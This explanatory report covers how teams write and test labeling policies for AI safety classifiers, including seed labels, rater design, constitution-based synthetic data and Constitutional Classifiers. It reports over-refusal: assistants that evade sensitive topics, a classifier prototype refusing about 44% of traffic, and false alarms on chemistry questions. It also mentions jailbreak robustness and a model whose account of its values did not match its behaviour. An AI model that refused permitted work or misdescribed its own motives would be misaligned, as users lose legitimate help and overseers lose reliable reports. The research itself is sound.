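If capable models from different vendors label an item differently under the same clause, the clause may allow both labels. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's specification for how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of the responses, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36%. Agreement among the three, measured by kappa, was 0.42. The study found that most disagreements came from different readings of the principles rather than carelessness.

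Models from one vendor have similar tendencies, so their agreement is weaker evidence about the clause. Real traffic is also better than invented test cases, because people tend to invent cases their policy already covers.

Some disagreements have nothing to do with the policy. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, compare a model's labels with human reference labels and look for a pattern in the mismatches. They then read five to ten examples of each pattern and sort them by cause. With locked-car examples added, their scheme looks like this:

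| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model misapplied a clear rule. | It flags a driver who asks about their own car. | Change the model or its instructions. |
| The reference label is wrong. | A person marked the same question harmful. | Correct the label. |
| The wording is unclear, but the intention isn't. | One labeler treats a rental car as the user's own, and another doesn't. | Rewrite the clause. |
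| Nobody has made the decision. | A repossession agent asks how to open a debtor's car. | Ask whoever owns the policy. |

Tai and Li rewrite a clause only when the same problem turns up in most of the examples they read for a pattern. Otherwise a team could end up adding a clause for every odd case.

Disagreements are easier to trace if every label comes with a reason. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they relied on for each item. An LLM labeler can easily do the same. If two models cite different guidelines, the reviewer knows which guidelines to reconcile.

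Another good test is to give the policy to someone who didn't help write it. Tai and Li describe a set of instructions for labeling how politicians claim credit for the results of European summits. Trained coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.78. Independent coders who had only the published instructions reached about 0.43. The first team seems to have relied partly on rules it hadn't written down, which an LLM labeler couldn't use either.

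### What detailed policies changed

Berlin and Swanda compared six definitions of each category: four published ones, their own paragraph, and the full constitution. GPT-5.4 applied them to 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. For hate speech, any two sources of labels, including human annotators, differed on 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000. For nonviolent crime, which covers offenses from piracy to drug manufacturing, they differed on 209 to 587 per 1,000. Two datasets with a column called "nonviolent crime" may therefore have very different labels.

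They then gave the full constitutions to people and to models. The table shows how many conversations per 1,000 did not get a unanimous intent label.

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Nonviolent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

Berlin and Swanda conclude that models follow a long policy more faithfully than people do. They found that annotators tended to assign a conversation only one category when several applied, and to react to alarming words without checking the required elements.

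However, the gap for nonviolent crime may have a narrower cause. People split on 118 of the 392 conversations, or 301 per 1,000. Berlin and Swanda report that only one of four annotators flagged about 100 similar requests, such as one for a free download of a copyrighted movie, even though the constitution lists piracy as a crime. If most of these are among the 118, people split on only about 20 other conversations, while the models split on about 33 in total. A short briefing on piracy might have closed the gap.

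The main result comes from WildChat, a public collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. For each category, Berlin and Swanda sampled 200 conversations that their system flagged and 1,000 that it didn't, then weighted the results to match real traffic. Six models labeled each conversation, once with the paragraph and once with the constitution. The largest improvement was for harassing intent, where disagreement between GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 22.9 conversations per 1,000 with the paragraph to 0.4 with the constitution, a 57-fold reduction. The smallest was for hateful content, where disagreement between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus fell from 2.5 to 1.7.

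A long policy also needs a capable labeler. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of the GPT-5.4 models, still disagreed with Opus about harassing intent on 5.9 conversations per 1,000. In 93% of their disagreements over whether to flag a conversation at all, Nano was the one that flagged it, often because it matched a harmful keyword and ignored the exclusions.

### Why agreement isn't enough

Models can agree more often just because they flag fewer conversations. Suppose two models each flag 30 of 1,000 conversations, and 20 of those are the same. They disagree on 20 conversations, and kappa is 0.66. Under a much narrower policy, each model flags only one conversation, and they flag different ones. Disagreements fall from 20 to 2, but kappa also falls, to about zero.

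This matters for Berlin and Swanda's results because labelers following their harassment constitution flag only unambiguous cases, and they measure disagreements per 1,000 conversations, which doesn't correct for how rare positive cases are. They warn that some categories had few positive cases, as few as 16 for harassment. The 57-fold figure is therefore weak evidence about how well the models agree on real harassment.

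A comparison with human labels is more informative. On HarmBench, the first harassment constitution had an F1 score of 0.47 and missed 65% of the conversations that people had labeled as harassment. Version 1.5 reached 0.65 and missed 48%. The improvement is real but small. These rates imply that people had labeled about 40 conversations as harassment, of which the first version caught about 14 and version 1.5 about 21, and that false alarms fell from about six to four.

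Most of the early misses came from a decision about what to permit. The first version of the policy excluded political criticism of public figures, and 17 of its 26 misses were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. All four annotators labeled 23 of the 26 as harassment. If the team wanted to block defamation, the labels would be wrong even if every model agreed on how to apply the exclusion.

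Models may also agree because they rely on a label's name and ignore its definition. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* by attaching definitions to the wrong labels, so that the definition of a march might appear under "rally". Mistral-7B, a small model, followed the swapped definitions on only 3% to 13% of political texts. On 21% to 56%, it gave the label that would have been right before the swap. Training two small models on human labels made both follow the original meanings more closely, with little or no improvement in following the swapped definitions.

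Larger models probably do better, and swapped definitions are strange instructions for any labeler. The models in Berlin and Swanda's study clearly responded to the policy text, since their labels changed with it. This is still worth checking in other labelers, because one that relies on the word "harassment" rather than the policy text won't respond to a new clause. Tai and Li test for this by replacing label names with codes such as "L001" and measuring how much the results change. Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote five policies of different strictness for each subject to train their own classifier, so the same text can have different labels depending on the policy that comes with it.

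Berlin and Swanda work for a company that sells safeguards of this kind. They have withheld the constitutions because the documents contain detailed harmful examples, so outsiders can copy the method but can't repeat the tests with the same policies.

### Rules for reading rules

Some disagreements remain even with a 300-line policy. With the full constitutions, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 191 disagreements on the WildChat sample. Berlin and Swanda checked some of them by hand and judged most to be ambiguous, because a different clause supported each model's answer. More than 30 involved role-play about real people, and more than 20 involved slurs in educational settings.

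When a user asked, "how do people smoke meth?", GPT-5.4 flagged the question as seeking help with a crime, while Opus treated it as a request for information. The constitution permits a similar question about how people pirate software, but it doesn't settle whether the same rule applies to a more dangerous subject. Berlin and Swanda think many of these disagreements arise because some labelers are more suspicious of the user than others. They try to control this with a conservatism setting in their constitutions, such as "HIGH" or "MODERATE", but the models interpreted the same setting differently.

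Courts have a similar problem with statutes, and American judges use interpretive rules called canons to narrow the possible readings. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) turns this practice into 12 instructions for models. These include sticking to the ordinary meaning of the words, serving the rule's purpose even if that means departing from its literal text, and assuming that anything missing from a list was left out on purpose.

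The researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude and asked five models whether responses in WildChat complied with them. They measured disagreement by entropy. If p is the share of judges who think that a response complies, then

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented on more than half of the responses. The researchers then tried the 12 instructions on the five rules with the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. For a rule about recognizing universal equality, the best instruction lowered average entropy from 0.81 to 0.55.

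No instruction worked best for every clause. For a clause about preferring human control, the instruction about missing items lowered entropy from 0.64 to 0.43, while entropy was 0.67 with an instruction against stretching a rule to cases it doesn't address. A team adding such an instruction to its policy should test it on each clause.

He, Nadeem and colleagues also had a model rewrite five rules so that one judge, following each of the 12 instructions in turn, would give the same answer each time. Average entropy started between 0.27 and 0.41, and the best rewrites brought it below 0.1 for every rule. One rule changed from requiring a response to "discourage and oppose" torture to requiring it not to "promote or condone" torture. The new version is much easier to apply, since a response unrelated to torture, such as a soup recipe, clearly complies. But it's also weaker, because a response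 that describes torture neutrally might now pass.

Seven people reviewed the rewrites, and most thought the torture rule had kept its meaning. Another rewrite shows why a human check is necessary. One method kept whichever candidate produced the least disagreement, and it turned a rule about minimizing long-term risks to humanity into a demand for an original "song or rhyme" that promotes safety, because judges can easily agree on whether a response contains a song.

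### Deciding cases and testing again

A person therefore has to decide what the policy should mean, and how the team asks for that decision matters a lot. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to improve a policy for labeling what math tutors say to students. Six models from different vendors labeled 6,595 remarks under an early draft with 30 labels. The researchers then used the disagreements to direct two experts' work, and tested each revised policy on 4,032 other remarks.

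| Method | Time per expert | Accuracy of model labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early draft, unchanged | None | 53.4% |
| A model rewrites the policy alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edit a model's rewrites | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answer questions about the rules | 3.0 hours | 60.5% (best version) |
| Experts label disputed remarks and explain why | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts revise the policy in the usual way | Six months | 57.8% |

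Editing a model's rewrites probably helped so little because the model had to guess which side of each boundary the experts favored, and a wrong guess can still read well. When the experts labeled real cases without seeing the models' answers, they had to choose a side themselves. A model then turned their labels and reasons into policy clauses.

About 5.6 hours of expert time raised accuracy by 11.5 points, and the revised policy can be applied to any number of new remarks. But the two experts had already spent months on the project, so newcomers would need much longer, and accuracy was measured against the experts' own labels. The task was also unrelated to safety, where the harm from an error varies more.

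Berlin and Swanda had a model draft changes to the constitution, and a person accepted, edited or rejected each one. They kept the changes narrow. One clause established that a quoted threat in a news report isn't harmful content, and another that a user who asks for help improving a threat has harmful intent. Most drafts were on target, but some conflicted with earlier decisions or unrelated sections.

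Such conflicts are the reason to test again after every change. The simplest way is to save each case that led to a decision, along with its correct label, and run the whole collection each time. Tai and Li add one clause at a time and keep the model and its settings fixed, so they can tell which clause caused a change. They also measure the result on items they didn't use to find the problem. Their revisions reduced the targeted errors, but some helped only one of the two models tested. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) similarly warns that a prompt written for one model may give different results on another, so changing the labeler calls for the same tests as changing the policy.

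None of these tests will find a gap that every model fills the same way, so someone should also read a random sample of the items the models agree on and judge them by what the team wants. In the million-prompt example, the gap affected 3% of the prompts, so a random sample of 100 would have a 95% chance of including at least one affected prompt. Sampling only flagged prompts would be faster, since about half of them were questions the team wanted to permit. Twenty minutes of reading would probably have revealed the problem.

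## Choosing and labeling the seed examples

Once the policy holds up in testing, a few people apply it by hand to several hundred items. The team can use these seed labels to choose the labeler's model and prompt, set the score above which an item counts as harmful, train a first classifier, and estimate how often the labeler is wrong. The error estimate needs items that the team hasn't used for any of the other tasks.

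Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 200 seed items, and each prompt would be right on 85% of new items. Some prompts will score above 85% on these 200 by luck. If the prompts made their mistakes independently, the best one would score about 90%, and the team would choose it believing it was that accurate. Real prompts share many of their mistakes, so the overestimate is usually smaller. A second set of 200 items not used to choose the prompt would give an unbiased estimate, provided it also excludes any item used as a worked example in the prompt.

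Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, report a mild case. They compared several methods for training a hate speech classifier by AUC, the chance that a random hateful post scores higher than a random harmless one. The average AUC was 0.914 when they picked the best method for each dataset by its test score, and 0.906 for the best single method. They call the higher figure optimistic, though different datasets may really suit different methods.

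Setting a cutoff also takes more harmful items than a random sample contains. In the million-prompt example, 2% of the prompts are harmful, so 500 random prompts would include about ten harmful ones. A cutoff chosen to catch 90% of them would depend on one or two prompts. A common solution is to oversample items that a model has already flagged. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) studied hostility toward immigrants in German TikTok comments and drew 40% of its human-labeled sample from flagged comments, which made up 30% of the pool. The team then has to reweight error rates from such a sample to describe real traffic.

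### How many clean labels are enough

Before LLM labelers, researchers studied this question with labels from simple rules. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen et al., 2023) tested five ways of training on such labels on eight public datasets. These methods normally rely on a small set of clean human labels to choose settings, such as when to stop training. When the researchers replaced the clean set with more rule-made labels, the trained models were barely better than the rules themselves, and choosing the settings at random worked just as well.

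Even a few clean labels usually made the methods work, and the benefit mostly leveled off at about 30 per class. But the same labels were more useful as training data. With ten per class, a model trained only on clean labels beat one of the strongest rule-based methods on three of four text classification datasets. The same result took 10 to 20 labels per class on tasks about relations between words. For tagging names in text, it took 50 labeled sentences on one dataset and 400 on another.

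Training on the rule-made labels first and the clean ones afterwards worked well. With 50 clean labels per class, though, the rule-made labels added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets. The clean labels also helped less when more than 70% of them agreed with the rules, because labels that agree with a rule can't correct its mistakes.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) replied in *Stronger Than You Think* that the old datasets were too easy. They assembled harder ones and wrote better labeling rules. A model trained only on clean labels needed more than 1,000 of them to match the rule-based approach at sorting bank customers' questions and Amazon product reviews. At finding unfair clauses in terms of service, it still fell short when trained on all 200 available labels.

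The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. With 77 classes of bank questions and 31 classes of reviews, 1,000 labels come to about 13 per class for the questions and 32 for the reviews. The unfair clauses had nine classes, but more than 90% of the sentences belonged to one of them, which would leave fewer than 20 labels for the other eight. These results all fit a rule of thumb of ten to a few dozen clean labels per class, and more for hard tasks.

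A safety team should count the labels in its rarest category. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of prompts. At that rate, a random sample would need about 25,000 prompts to include ten self-harm examples.

### When a language model replaces the rules

LLM labels are usually much better than labels from keyword rules, which makes them a stronger alternative to human labels. Hakimi and colleagues trained four small language models on labels from crowd workers or from GPT-5.2, and tested them against human labels. The table shows two of the four models. The score is the average of the F1 scores for the "hostile" and "not hostile" labels.

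| Training labels | Cost | ModernGBERT | german-bert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3,800 from crowd workers | $316 | 0.726 | 0.740 |
| The same 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.760 | 0.736 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.771 | 0.718 |

The large GPT-5.2 set also beat the crowd labels on the two models not shown, so german-bert was the only model on which it didn't. An open-weight labeler, Qwen3.5, roughly matched the crowd. At these prices it's hard to justify paying crowd workers for training labels on a task like this one. But the researchers could only compare the labelers because they had 1,200 other comments with human labels to test on.

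In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), every classifier did better with human labels than with the same number of labels from Llama-3.3-70B. A much larger set of LLM labels narrowed the gap, but adding LLM labels to the human ones rarely improved results.

Shubeli and colleagues got better results by combining human and LLM labels. They trained BERT on one hate speech dataset, then adapted it to another that defined hate differently, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to label the new posts. With 200 human labels from the new dataset, adding Llama's high-confidence labels raised BERT's average AUC from 0.765 to 0.865. With 2,000 human labels, adding Llama's labels helped much less, raising the average AUC from 0.891 to 0.899.

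They also asked how many human labels it took to beat the best result without any. The combination needed between 200 and 800, depending on the datasets. Human labels alone beat that result in only two of six cases, even with 2,000 labels.

The human labels helped partly because Llama's errors followed a pattern. On one dataset, 35% of its confident labels were wrong, and 99% of those errors were harmless posts marked as hateful. Llama apparently had a lower threshold for labeling a post hateful than the people who built the dataset, and a few hundred human labels were enough to teach BERT the dataset's threshold. The labeler's quality also mattered. OLMo-1B, a much weaker model, got 41% of its confident labels wrong. Adding its labels to 200 human ones raised AUC by only 0.032, and adding them to 2,000 human ones didn't help at all.

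Seed labels can also train a classifier on patterns that don't hold in new data. On the official test set for HatEval, one of the datasets, the combined method scored 0.657 and 0.683, while Llama alone scored 0.763. Tweets with certain hashtags or terms had different rates of hate labels in HatEval's training and test data, so BERT may have learned associations that no longer held. A team should draw its seed items from the traffic its classifier will handle, and draw new ones when that traffic changes.

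### Google's method for unsafe advertisements

Other teams try to get more from each human label by choosing the items carefully. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how Google does this for ads that break its rules:

1. A language model reads a description of a violation, such as clickbait, and labels a large pool of ads.
2. Software groups similar ads into clusters, handling the flagged ads and the benign ads separately.
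3. Where a flagged cluster overlaps a benign one, the software picks out pairs of ads that are very similar but have opposite labels.
4. Experts label these pairs. If there are too many, the pairs that cover more of the pool take priority.
5. The team splits the expert labels at random, using one part to train the model further and the other to evaluate it.
6. The improved model labels the pool again, and the loop repeats until it agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

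One such pair of safety prompts might be "How do I open my car without the key?" and "How do I open a car without the key?" If the model permits one and flags the other, an expert's answer shows the model whether "my" should affect the decision.

Krause and Chang compared this method with training on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. They used two small Gemini models and two tasks, one harder than the other. The table shows Cohen's kappa, which in the model rows measures agreement with the experts.

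| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 1.8B model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8B model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3.25B model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25B model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

For the larger model, 250 to 450 expert-labeled training examples clearly beat 100,000 crowd labels. The smaller model got the same result from far fewer labels, but its kappa of 0.13 is so close to chance that the model may have been too weak for the task.

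The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show why the method worked. The expert set had better annotators, harder items and a higher share of violations, about 40% compared with 5% in the crowd data. Krause and Chang didn't report a version in which experts labeled random ads. The evaluation items also came from the same borderline pairs as the training items, which probably favored the model trained on such pairs. The kappas therefore don't measure performance on ordinary ads.

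The method also took more human judgments than there were training examples, roughly 800 to 1,400 counting the evaluation items and two experts per item. It used 220 to 400 times fewer training examples. The 10,000 in the title comes from larger models in use at Google, for which Krause and Chang give no scores.

### Random items or borderline ones

Where researchers did compare chosen items with random ones, the advantage was small. Shubeli and colleagues sent people the posts on which BERT and Llama disagreed most. Llama's label was wrong on 40% of these posts and on 26% of randomly chosen ones, so people corrected many more errors. But the resulting classifiers were hardly any better. With 200 human labels, all five ways of choosing posts came within 0.01 AUC of each other on average.

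Choosing the posts Llama was least sure about reduced the labeling needed in some cases. On the two transfers to the dataset where Llama over-flagged most, this method took 800 labels to beat the best result without human labels, while random choice took 1,200 and 1,600.

Hakimi and colleagues tested four selection methods, and none reliably beat random sampling. They had already used a language model to cut 277,902 comments down to the 25,974 about immigration, and they think most of the benefit of selection came from this filter. So for rare harms, finding enough candidate items probably matters more than the method used to choose among them.

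A seed set should include both borderline and random items. Borderline items help expose gaps in the policy and teach the labeler how to decide close cases. A team with time for 600 items could draw 300 of each and reserve the random ones to measure how often the labeler is wrong on real traffic.

### Experts or crowd workers

Google's crowd labels agreed poorly with its experts' labels, but those comparisons used the most confusing ads. Crowd workers did better on the TikTok comments. Hakimi and colleagues recruited eight workers, kept the six who passed a qualification test, and had an expert relabel 120 comments without seeing the workers' labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority label on 88% of the comments (kappa 0.73), and on 96% of those where the crowd was unanimous.

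The expert's average kappa with individual workers was lower, at 0.65, and the workers' kappa with each other was only 0.47. Each worker made some mistakes that the others didn't, and voting removed many of them. A team could therefore have several crowd workers label everything and pay an expert to settle only the split votes.

This works when an ordinary reader can understand the item. If five people without chemistry training vote on whether a synthesis step is dangerous, their majority answer can't replace a chemist's. Experts also matter more when the policy is complicated. Krause and Chang found that their method reliably beat crowd labels only when agreement between the experts (kappa) was above about 0.8, so hiring experts who read the policy differently may gain little.

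### More items or more raters

With a fixed budget, each extra rater per item means fewer items. Suppose a team can afford 900 judgments and wants to compare two labeling prompts. One is wrong on 10% of items and the other on 12%, though the team doesn't know this. Each human rater is wrong 10% of the time, and all the mistakes are independent. If three people vote on an item, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

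3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The formula from the discussion of random errors then gives the error rates the team would measure.

| | 900 items, one rater | 300 items, three raters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong human labels | 10% | 2.8% |
| Measured error, better prompt | 18.0% | 12.2% |
| Measured error, worse prompt | 19.6% | 14.1% |
| Chance of picking the better prompt | 86% | 77% |

Labeling 900 items with one rater each is better for choosing a prompt. The raters' mistakes make both prompts look worse by similar amounts, and the extra items make the comparison more precise. Using three raters per item is much better for estimating the error rate, because it gives an estimate of 12.2% when the true rate is 10%, while one rater gives 18%.

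One rater per example is also better for training. Under the sample penalty for random errors, 900 single-rater labels with a 10% error rate are equivalent to about 576 clean ones, while 300 labels decided by a majority of three raters, with a 2.8% error rate, are equivalent to about 267. Hakimi and colleagues used one rater for each of the 3,800 training comments and three to six for each of the 1,200 evaluation comments.

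The example assumes that raters make independent mistakes, which isn't true if they all misread the same clause.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studied the trade-off with simulations based on real ratings. One example, with 2,500 judgments about toxic comments, compared two simulated models, one slightly worse than the other. The better model scored higher on accuracy against the majority label 86% of the time with one rater per item, 70% with five and 65% with ten. The simulated models gave as many answers per item as there were raters, so the exact figures may not apply to a classifier that gives one fixed answer.

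More raters help when the team wants to know how opinion is divided. If 55% of people find one joke harmful and 95% find another harmful, a majority vote labels both harmful without showing the difference. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) recommends more than ten raters per item for measuring such differences, and says that about 1,000 judgments in total can be enough.

That budget may be enough for a statistical test but too small for a safety dataset. In a simulation based on chatbot conversations, *Forest vs Tree* reached a significant result with 500 judgments at 80 raters per conversation. Those judgments cover only about six conversations, too few for nine categories of harm.

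These simulations also treated every judgment as coming from a new person. In practice one rater labels many items, and a strict rater is strict on all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, reran the analysis for toxic comments that the same raters had labeled in batches of 20. Telling two models apart reliably by accuracy took 2,500 judgments instead of 500. A team should spread its items over more people where it can, and record who labeled each item.

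### How instructions shape the answers

People who write seed examples tend to imitate the ones in their instructions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets of questions written by crowd workers. On average, 73% of the examples in the instructions followed one pattern, and so did about 60% of the questions people wrote. In one dataset, 36% of the examples asked for a name, as did 57% of the training questions. When Parmar and colleagues collected new questions for two of the datasets without showing the writers any examples, the patterns were much less common.

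Models trained only on questions that followed the pattern in the examples did worse on the rest, with F1 falling from 55.9 to 42.2 on average for the smaller models. If a team asks people for harmful prompts and every example begins with "How do I make", its classifier may miss a request phrased as a story. Parmar and colleagues suggest giving each writer a different random set of examples from a growing pool.

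Their study was about writing items, but the wording of a question also affects how people label. When Hakimi and colleagues asked crowd workers in a single question whether a comment was hostile to immigrants, agreement (kappa) was only 0.175. They then asked workers first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed those groups negatively. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49 on a similar measure.

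Splitting the question in two also reduced the share of comments GPT-5.2 flagged, from 30% to 22%. Crowd workers agreed with 49% of the flags from the single question and 61% of those from the pair. The single question seems to have led GPT-5.2 to flag comments that mentioned immigration and sounded angry, even if the anger was about something else. For the locked-car policy, a team could ask whether the user wants to open a vehicle, and then whether the user states or implies that the owner hasn't agreed.

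### Who the raters are

Clear questions don't remove differences in how groups of people rate text, such as those Röttger and colleagues cite for African American English. Two of the datasets in Pandita and colleagues' simulations were created partly to study such differences. For DICES, 123 people from varied backgrounds each rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. D3code has offensiveness ratings from 4,309 people in 21 countries. Most seed sets come from far narrower groups. The six crowd workers who labeled the TikTok comments all lived in Germany and were mostly white, and Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that a more diverse panel might have labeled some comments differently.

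Adding raters from the same group doesn't help with this. If 30% of one group and 70% of another find a joke harmful, a majority of five random raters from the first group would label it harmful 16% of the time, compared with 84% for the second group. With 15 raters from each group, the figures would be 5% and 95%. The labels would become more consistent but depend even more on which group the team had hired.

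A language model can give a rough idea of a missing group's views. According to *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), a model's single estimate of how a group would rate an item is about as accurate as the average of three to five ratings from members of that group. If V is the variance of opinion within the group, the average of k random members has an expected squared error of V ÷ k. The model's expected squared error is its squared bias plus its variance. Asking the model again reduces only the variance, which is already small, while adding members keeps reducing the error of the human average. With more than about five members, the human average is more accurate than the model.

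The model's estimates could help a team decide which items to show to a more varied panel. For those items, the team should keep every individual rating along with the majority label. If the policy owner later decides that ratings from the people a slur targets should count more than ratings from bystanders, the team can recompute the labels without hiring raters again.

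## Generating training examples from a written constitution

Random samples of real prompts contain few examples of rare harms such as self-harm. A team can get more by having a language model write them from the labeling policy, or constitution. Each prompt is labeled according to the rule it was written from. If a model writes a prompt for the rule "help with stealing a vehicle", the prompt enters the dataset as harmful before anyone has read it. This is fast and cheap, but the label is right only if the rule is right and the model wrote what the rule describes.

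### Constitutions for assistants

Anthropic first used the method to train an assistant. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted the assistant to avoid harmful answers without collecting any human labels for harm. They wrote 16 short principles, one of which favors the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would give, and used them as follows:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer.
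2. The model criticizes its answer in light of a randomly chosen principle, then rewrites it. It does this four times.
3. The researchers train a new model on the rewritten answers.
4. The new model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model picks the less harmful one according to a random principle.
5. The researchers use these choices as preference data for further training.

The principles replaced only the human labels for harm, so people still did a lot of the work. Crowd workers had written 42,496 of the provocative prompts, a model added 140,335 more, and people supplied all 135,296 comparisons of how helpful answers were.

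Those human labels, which Anthropic had collected in earlier work, probably had a systematic bias toward evasion. Crowd workers had to choose the more harmless of two answers, and "I can't answer that" is always harmless. The assistant trained on those labels often refused to discuss sensitive subjects. The assistant trained on the principles was almost never evasive, but when trained for too long it became preachy and added reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

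Bai and colleagues reworded some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve, though they judged this by reading samples rather than measuring it. They also tested using more principles and found no clear difference in harmlessness scores. A team with a few hours to work on its constitution should therefore probably revise the rules that produce bad examples before adding new rules.

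Constitutions have since become much longer. The 2026 version of Claude's constitution has 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens (words or parts of words). According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses the constitution to generate conversations where it might be relevant, answers that follow it, and rankings of possible answers.

With so much synthetic text, it's hard to tell whether a model has learned the constitution's values or just picked up habits from polished writing. *Constitutional adapters* controls for this by running nearly the same pipeline on an invented handbook about careful work, which has sections such as "Mistakes and spoiled work" but doesn't mention ethics or AI. If a model trained on the handbook changes as much as one trained on the constitution, the values weren't responsible for the change.

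A single constitution can also shape several stages of training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), Claude models wrote documents describing the rules, as well as questions to which the rules applied. A smaller model answered the questions with access to the constitution, and the researchers kept only answers and reasoning that were consistent with it. They trained the smaller model on these without showing it the constitution, then used another Claude model to reward new answers that followed the rules. A badly worded rule could therefore cause the same mistake in the documents, the filter and the rewards.

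Data added later can undo this training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes models that were trained on documents about a charter and then trained further. One model followed the charter 90% of the time when the later examples were ambiguous, but small amounts of conflicting data made it follow the charter much less reliably. When asked, it still described the charter's motives as its own. Reviewers should therefore look for examples in the later training data that contradict the constitution, and not rely on the model's account of its values.

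### Rules for a classifier

A safety classifier needs examples of what to permit as well as what to block, so for Constitutional Classifiers Sharma and colleagues used two lists of rules. Their published example is a classifier for chemical weapons. The harmful list covers obtaining, making and using such weapons. The harmless list has more than 100 short entries, which fall into three groups:

- ordinary chemistry, such as how soap works
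- harmful requests that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as making a fake ID
- harmless requests about other subjects, such as writing a movie review

The harmless list includes fake IDs because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons, and without such examples it might learn to flag anything criminal. Other entries use words from the harmful rules in an innocent sense, such as "Increasing concentration when working", which is about paying attention.

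The lists become a trained classifier in seven steps:

1. A model that doesn't refuse requests writes questions for each rule.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to each question.
3. Another model removes accidental refusals, which would otherwise enter the dataset as examples of harmful text.
4. Models and software create variations of each example by translating it, paraphrasing it or disguising it as an attacker might.
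5. The team adds ordinary questions and answers collected from contractors.
6. The team trains one classifier to check users' questions and another to check the assistant's answers as it writes them.
7. The team chooses the cutoffs that catch the most attacks while keeping false positives below set limits.

The finished system blocked more than 95% of attack attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the assistant alone. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. An earlier prototype refused about 44% of real traffic. Between the two versions, Sharma and colleagues expanded the harmless rules, but they also changed the harmful rules, the cutoffs, the model and the amount of data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the harmless rules.

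### What the permitted side is worth

In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues isolated the effect of the examples generated from the harmless list by retraining the classifiers without them, while keeping the contractors' ordinary questions and answers. Robustness to attacks fell by over 40%.

Removing harmless examples from a classifier's training data makes it miss more attacks, because the team has to raise the cutoff for flagging to limit false alarms. Suppose a team tests a classifier on 1,000 harmless questions and 100 harmful ones, and will accept five false alarms. If all but five harmless questions score below 0.3, the team can flag everything above 0.3 and might catch 90 of the harmful ones. A classifier trained without examples of permitted chemistry might give dozens of homework questions scores of up to 0.8. The team would then have to raise the cutoff to 0.8, and might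 catch only 50 of the harmful questions.

Sharma and colleagues also removed each of the three groups of harmless rules in turn. Performance fell every time, especially for the classifier that checks answers, but no group was clearly the most important for both classifiers. In preliminary tests, they reduced false positives by adding the subjects a classifier wrongly refused to the harmless list and training again. This is a practical way for a team without a good harmless list to build one, since the classifier's mistakes show which entries are missing.

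The harmless list in the published example may have had gaps. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifiers' limited understanding of technical material, and they found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes. Another possible explanation is that the harmless list mostly covers household, industrial and school chemistry. An expert could add the advanced topics that working chemists ask about, which might help. The published experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

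Ordinary users who ask about chemistry also get more false alarms than average. Among 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, the assistant refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, which is about nine times the 0.38-point increase across all traffic. A team that measured only average traffic would probably miss these false alarms, since chemists are a small share of users.

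None of these experiments measures how much an hour of human work improves a classifier. Removing the harmless examples shows how much a large body of generated text helped, but that text came from a short list, and Sharma and colleagues don't report how long the list took to write. A language model might have drafted an equally good one in a minute. A direct test would compare classifiers trained on text generated from a model's draft of the list, from the same draft after ten hours of expert editing, and from the draft after 100 hours.

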